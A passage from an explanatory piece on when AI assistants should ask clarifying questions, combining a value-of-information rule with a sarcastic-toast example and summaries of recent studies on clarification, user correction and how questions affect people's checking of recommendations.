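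Dong, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Value of Information*, state the general rule. Let $b$ be the learner's current beliefs, $V(b)$ the expected value of the best action given those beliefs, and $b_y$ what the learner would believe after hearing answer $y$ to question $q$. The learner should ask if

$$\sum_y p(y \mid q,b)\,V(b_y)\;-\;V(b)\;>\;c$$

where $c$ is the cost of the question. In the toast example, $V(b)$ is $-0.27L$, and the sum is zero if every answer settles the matter.

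But an answer can be sarcastic too. An owner who is asked "Did you like it?" may reply "Oh, I adored it." The rule makes it possible to compare questions that get answers of different quality:

| What the assistant does | Chance of a mistake afterwards | Worth doing if it costs less than |
|---|---|---|
| Acts immediately | 27% | – |
| Asks "Did you like it?" and gets an answer as unreliable as the first remark | 23% | $0.04L$ |
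| Offers a charred and a golden slice, and the owner takes the kind they like 90% of the time | 10% | $0.17L$ |
| Asks a question that settles the matter | 0% | $0.27L$ |

Asking the owner for another verdict helps very little, while offering a choice helps about four times as much. The assistant can ask about the preference directly, with "Shall I make it lighter tomorrow?" It doesn't need to ask "Were you being sarcastic?", which spoils the joke and still leaves it to work out what the owner wants.

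Dong and colleagues tested their rule with two language models on guessing games, medical diagnosis, flight booking and online shopping. It matched or beat the best hand-tuned alternative in 18 of 20 conditions. It did less well when the penalty for asking a question was very high. In one test, it scored −0.96 at the highest penalty, whereas asking nothing would have scored 0. The rule also assumes that every question carries the same penalty, so it treats the tenth question as no more annoying than the first.

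Asking is less valuable when people can easily correct a mistake. If the owner can swap the slice for a small penalty $k$, acting immediately carries an average penalty of only $0.27k$. *Rational Clarification by Assistive Agents via Value-of-Information Reasoning* (Nguyen-Hien, Teh and colleagues, 2026) describes REVOIR, a system that compares the value of asking with the value of acting and perhaps being corrected. On a set of ambiguous factual questions, REVOIR asked less when users could correct its answers. In simulated cooking tasks with hidden preferences, such as non-dairy milk, it satisfied 56–59% of preferences. A model trained to ask clarifying questions satisfied 44% and asked about five times as many questions.

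Language models played the users in those tests. A sarcastic owner would be harder to handle because their corrections may be sarcastic too. "Great job" about a burnt dinner is a correction, and a learner that takes it as praise can't assume its mistakes will be easy to correct.

### What questions do to the people who answer them

People seem to find a few good questions easy to answer. *Conversational Interaction for LLM-Based Clinical Text-to-SQL* (2026) studied doctors and other health workers searching a clinical database in plain language. Users and the system resolved 40 of 42 clarification exchanges, 36 of them in a single round. The two unresolved exchanges came at the end of a session, when the user had stopped replying. Peng and colleagues found that asking people which features mattered to them, as well as which option they preferred, did not significantly increase their effort.

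In practice, some assistants rarely ask. *SWE-chat* (Baumann, Padmakumar and colleagues, 2026) examined coding-agent sessions that programmers had agreed to share. Claude Code stopped to ask for clarification in about 3% of turns, while users interrupted it or objected to its work on about half of their prompts. Giving a model more time to think may not help, since Nguyen-Hien and colleagues found that ordinary reasoning models asked fewer questions when set to reason for longer.

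Questions also have a less obvious drawback. In *Is That Clear?*, Zheng, Zheng and colleagues (2026) gave 180 people everyday decisions, such as choosing a smart lock or planning a trip. Half first answered two questions about their preferences, and the others received recommendations immediately. Two of the three recommendations each person saw broke one of the stated requirements.

| | No questions | Two questions first |
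|---|---|---|
| Average time spent reading a recommendation | 81 seconds | 55 seconds |
| Accepted correct recommendations unchanged | 61% | 76% |
| Accepted faulty recommendations unchanged | 39% | 52% |
| Satisfaction with the assistant, out of 7 | 4.9 | 5.3 |

People who had answered questions felt better understood and checked less. They were worst at catching errors in the part of the decision that a question had covered, such as a plan that respects someone's wish for professional installation of the lock but misses the one-week deadline. People accepted 60% of recommendations with such errors, compared with 43% when the error was in a part that no question had covered. The recommendations also followed people's answers, so the experiment can't separate the effect of being asked from the effect of getting a more personal recommendation.

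A preference learner gets weaker evidence from feedback that follows a question. If an owner has just answered the assistant's question about how they like their toast and then says "Fine, thanks" to the whole breakfast, they may have said it without checking the eggs.
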